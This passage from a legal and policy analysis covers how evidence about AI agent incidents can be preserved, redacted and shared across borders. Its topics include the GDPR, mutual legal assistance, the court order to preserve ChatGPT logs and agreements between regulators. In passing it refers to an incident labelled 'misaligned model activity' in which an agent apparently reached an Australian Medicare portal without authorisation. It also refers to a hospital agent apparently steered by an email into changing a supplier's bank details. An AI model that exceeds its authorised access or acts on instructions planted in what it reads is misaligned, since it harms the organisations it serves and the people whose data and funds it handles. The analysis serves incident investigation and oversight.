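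Other laws restrict disclosure. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court order is not sufficient grounds for transferring personal data unless a treaty supports it or the transfer meets the GDPR's other conditions. France makes it a crime to send certain business documents abroad for use in foreign proceedings outside treaty channels, and China requires official approval before anyone gives a foreign court or police force data stored there. The US Stored Communications Act generally stops providers from giving the content of customers' communications directly to a foreign government. The US Supreme Court held in 1987 that a foreign law against disclosure does not stop an American court from ordering a party to produce evidence, so a company may have to break one country's law to comply with another's.

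Mutual legal assistance, in which one government gathers evidence for another, avoids that choice but is slow. In 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama found that requests to the United States took about ten months on average. At that pace, a log kept for 30 days would be deleted long before anyone asked for it. Under the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which both Australia and the United States have joined, one state can ask another to have data preserved for at least 60 days. Once a formal request arrives, preservation continues until a decision is made. This works only if police send the preservation request before the log is deleted.

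The hospital has two routes that are more direct. Under EU rules due to apply from August 18, 2026, authorities in a criminal case can order a service provider to produce electronic evidence within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency, even if the provider is based outside the EU. It is unclear whether these rules cover agent vendors. If the hospital sues in Ireland, or is about to, it can ask a US federal court to order a company in the US to produce documents for the Irish case. Either route would probably take more effort than a well-drafted export clause.

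### Privilege, secrecy and definitions

Legal privilege protects confidential communications between clients and their lawyers. Companies often hire forensic investigators through a law firm in the hope that privilege will cover the investigators' report, but it doesn't always. Optus, an Australian telecoms company, tried to withhold a Deloitte report on its 2022 data breach. The Federal Court found that legal advice had not been the report's dominant purpose, and Optus lost its appeal in 2024.

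Privilege normally protects legal advice and analysis, not the underlying facts, so a trace doesn't become privileged just because a lawyer has a copy. But in most US federal courts, a company that voluntarily gives a privileged report to one authority can no longer withhold it from private plaintiffs. A US developer facing lawsuits at home therefore has a reason to refuse to share such a report with a foreign regulator, even if it has nothing to hide from that regulator.

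Server logs can reveal an unfixed flaw or how an agency detects intruders. Australia would have good reason to withhold such details from OpenAI, and OpenAI would have similar reasons to protect its monitoring. Each side might then withhold entries that the other needs to interpret its own. Any restriction should have an end date, because secrecy is harder to justify once the affected portal has been repaired or closed.

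Definitions cause trouble earlier, when someone decides which office should handle a report. The staff who read the email about the Medicare case treated it as a software vulnerability, the prime minister called it a hack, and OpenAI called it "misaligned model activity". Australia's general duty to report data breaches covers only personal information, so it apparently did not apply. A request for mutual assistance may also depend on whether the conduct is a crime in both countries, and computer offences usually require that a person knew the access was unauthorised. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke wants to close that gap. He said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded", according to a Guardian report relayed by Bot Mutiny.

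### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

A court can also require a company to keep records it has promised to delete. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in 2023 and wanted ChatGPT's outputs as evidence. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise delete, even when a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

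OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days. It objected that the order to keep them conflicted with its privacy commitments, but the district judge left the order in place. The order covered ordinary ChatGPT accounts and business customers who used the models through OpenAI's API, except those with zero-retention agreements. It did not cover ChatGPT's enterprise and education versions.

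The American order to keep chats was in tension with European users' right to erasure under the GDPR. OpenAI could cite the GDPR's exception for data needed in legal claims, but that exception covers only what is necessary, and most of the chats had nothing to do with newspapers. An American order is not in itself a legal obligation that the GDPR recognises as grounds for keeping data. A European regulator could have accepted the retention as temporary and well secured, or found it far too broad.

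OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on September 26, 2025, but it had to retain those it had already saved. The court later ordered it to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and the district judge upheld that order in January 2026. Sampling and redaction made the evidence usable without full disclosure, but by then OpenAI had spent months keeping far more than the plaintiffs would receive.

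If the hospital's agent had run on an affected account that summer, OpenAI would have kept some of the agent's outputs longer than the period in the vendor's contract. The hospital might never have known, and it would have had no right to use the logs in its own dispute. Its contract should therefore require the vendor to report any preservation order that affects the hospital's data, unless the law forbids it.

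### What the hospital could send its US vendor

Most of the relevant records reached the vendor while the agent was working, so the hospital needed a lawful basis for the transfer before it started using the agent. The vendor handles data on the hospital's instructions when running the agent, but an investigation changes the purpose, because in a dispute the vendor also wants the data for its own defence. The hospital should therefore decide again what to send.

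This division would be defensible under the GDPR, though a data protection lawyer should check it:

| Record | Personal data it may contain | What could go to the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Rules applied, decisions and times of tool calls | None, without the clerk's code | Everything |
| Email 8841 and its attachment | Names and phone numbers of the supplier's staff | The full wording of any instruction, with personal details masked |
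| Old and new bank details | The account number, if the holder is an individual | The last four digits |
| Clerk C-14's approval and the saved screen | The clerk's conduct at work | The decision and times, and the screen with unrelated details masked |
| Other emails in the inbox | Patients' names and treatment | Search results as counts, with no text |
| Owner of the receiving account | Details of a suspected offence | Nothing; these belong with the bank and the police |

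Replacing the clerk's name with a code, such as C-14, may not exempt the record from the GDPR. The EU's Court of Justice held in September 2025 that coded data can stop being personal for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. But this vendor supplies the approval screen, so it probably has the clerks' logins and could identify the clerk.

Masking also interferes with integrity checks. If the hospital blacks out one phone number, the file's fingerprint no longer matches the one in the log. To prevent this, the software should fingerprint each field separately when it writes the entry, so that the vendor can verify the visible fields and see that a hidden one exists. But a plain fingerprint of a short number is easy to reverse. An Irish bank account number has eight digits, so for a known branch there are 100 million possibilities, and a computer that tests ten million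 a second would find the right one within ten seconds. The software should therefore add a long random value to each field before computing the fingerprint, and the hospital should not share the random values for hidden fields.

### Redaction, inspection and agreements

Redaction is the cheapest solution, and the hospital can do it without anyone's permission. But the hospital decides what to hide, and it has a financial interest in the result. The vendor might reasonably suspect that a masked part of the approval screen held a warning that the clerk ignored. An independent expert in Ireland could compare the original and redacted versions and confirm that only personal details are missing.

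European regulators treat remote access by a separate company outside the EU as a transfer, even if no file moves. If the hospital kept the records in Ireland and let the vendor inspect them remotely, it would therefore still need a legal basis. It would, however, avoid leaving a second copy abroad and could record every page the vendor opened. It would be better to have the expert run the vendor's searches locally and send back only the answers.

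Inspection on the holder's premises can work between countries whose relations are poor. For years China kept US inspectors from fully reviewing the work of audit firms there. In 2022 the two sides agreed that the inspectors could see complete working papers in Hong Kong, with view-only access to some personal information. The agreement probably came then because the United States had threatened to remove Chinese companies from its stock exchanges. Australia can't make a comparable threat against OpenAI. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI has begun admitting outside researchers to its internal systems in a pilot programme, but Apollo Research can examine only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI may withhold some material.

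An agreement between regulators would help with cases like the Medicare portal, where the affected party has no contract. Securities regulators have such an agreement through their international organisation, IOSCO. Under it, more than 120 authorities help each other obtain bank and trading records, and members must show that their own law lets them collect and share those records. This condition would be difficult to meet for AI because regulators can share only what they can obtain, and the United States has no federal regulator for AI incidents. Until it has one, an agreement with the United States would mostly cover information that developers volunteer.

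PM&C's terms of reference mention Australia's work towards common international standards for reporting safety incidents. Common definitions would be a useful start, since an authority could recognise another's report without first deciding whether it concerns a vulnerability or an intrusion. A preservation rule would help investigators more, because one authority could ask another to freeze an agent's trace on the day it learns of an incident, and they could settle who may read it later. The agreement would also need a staffed contact point in each country. OpenAI's warning to Australia waited in a public mailbox until the next daily check. The Budapest Convention already requires its members to keep a contact point available around the clock for cybercrime.
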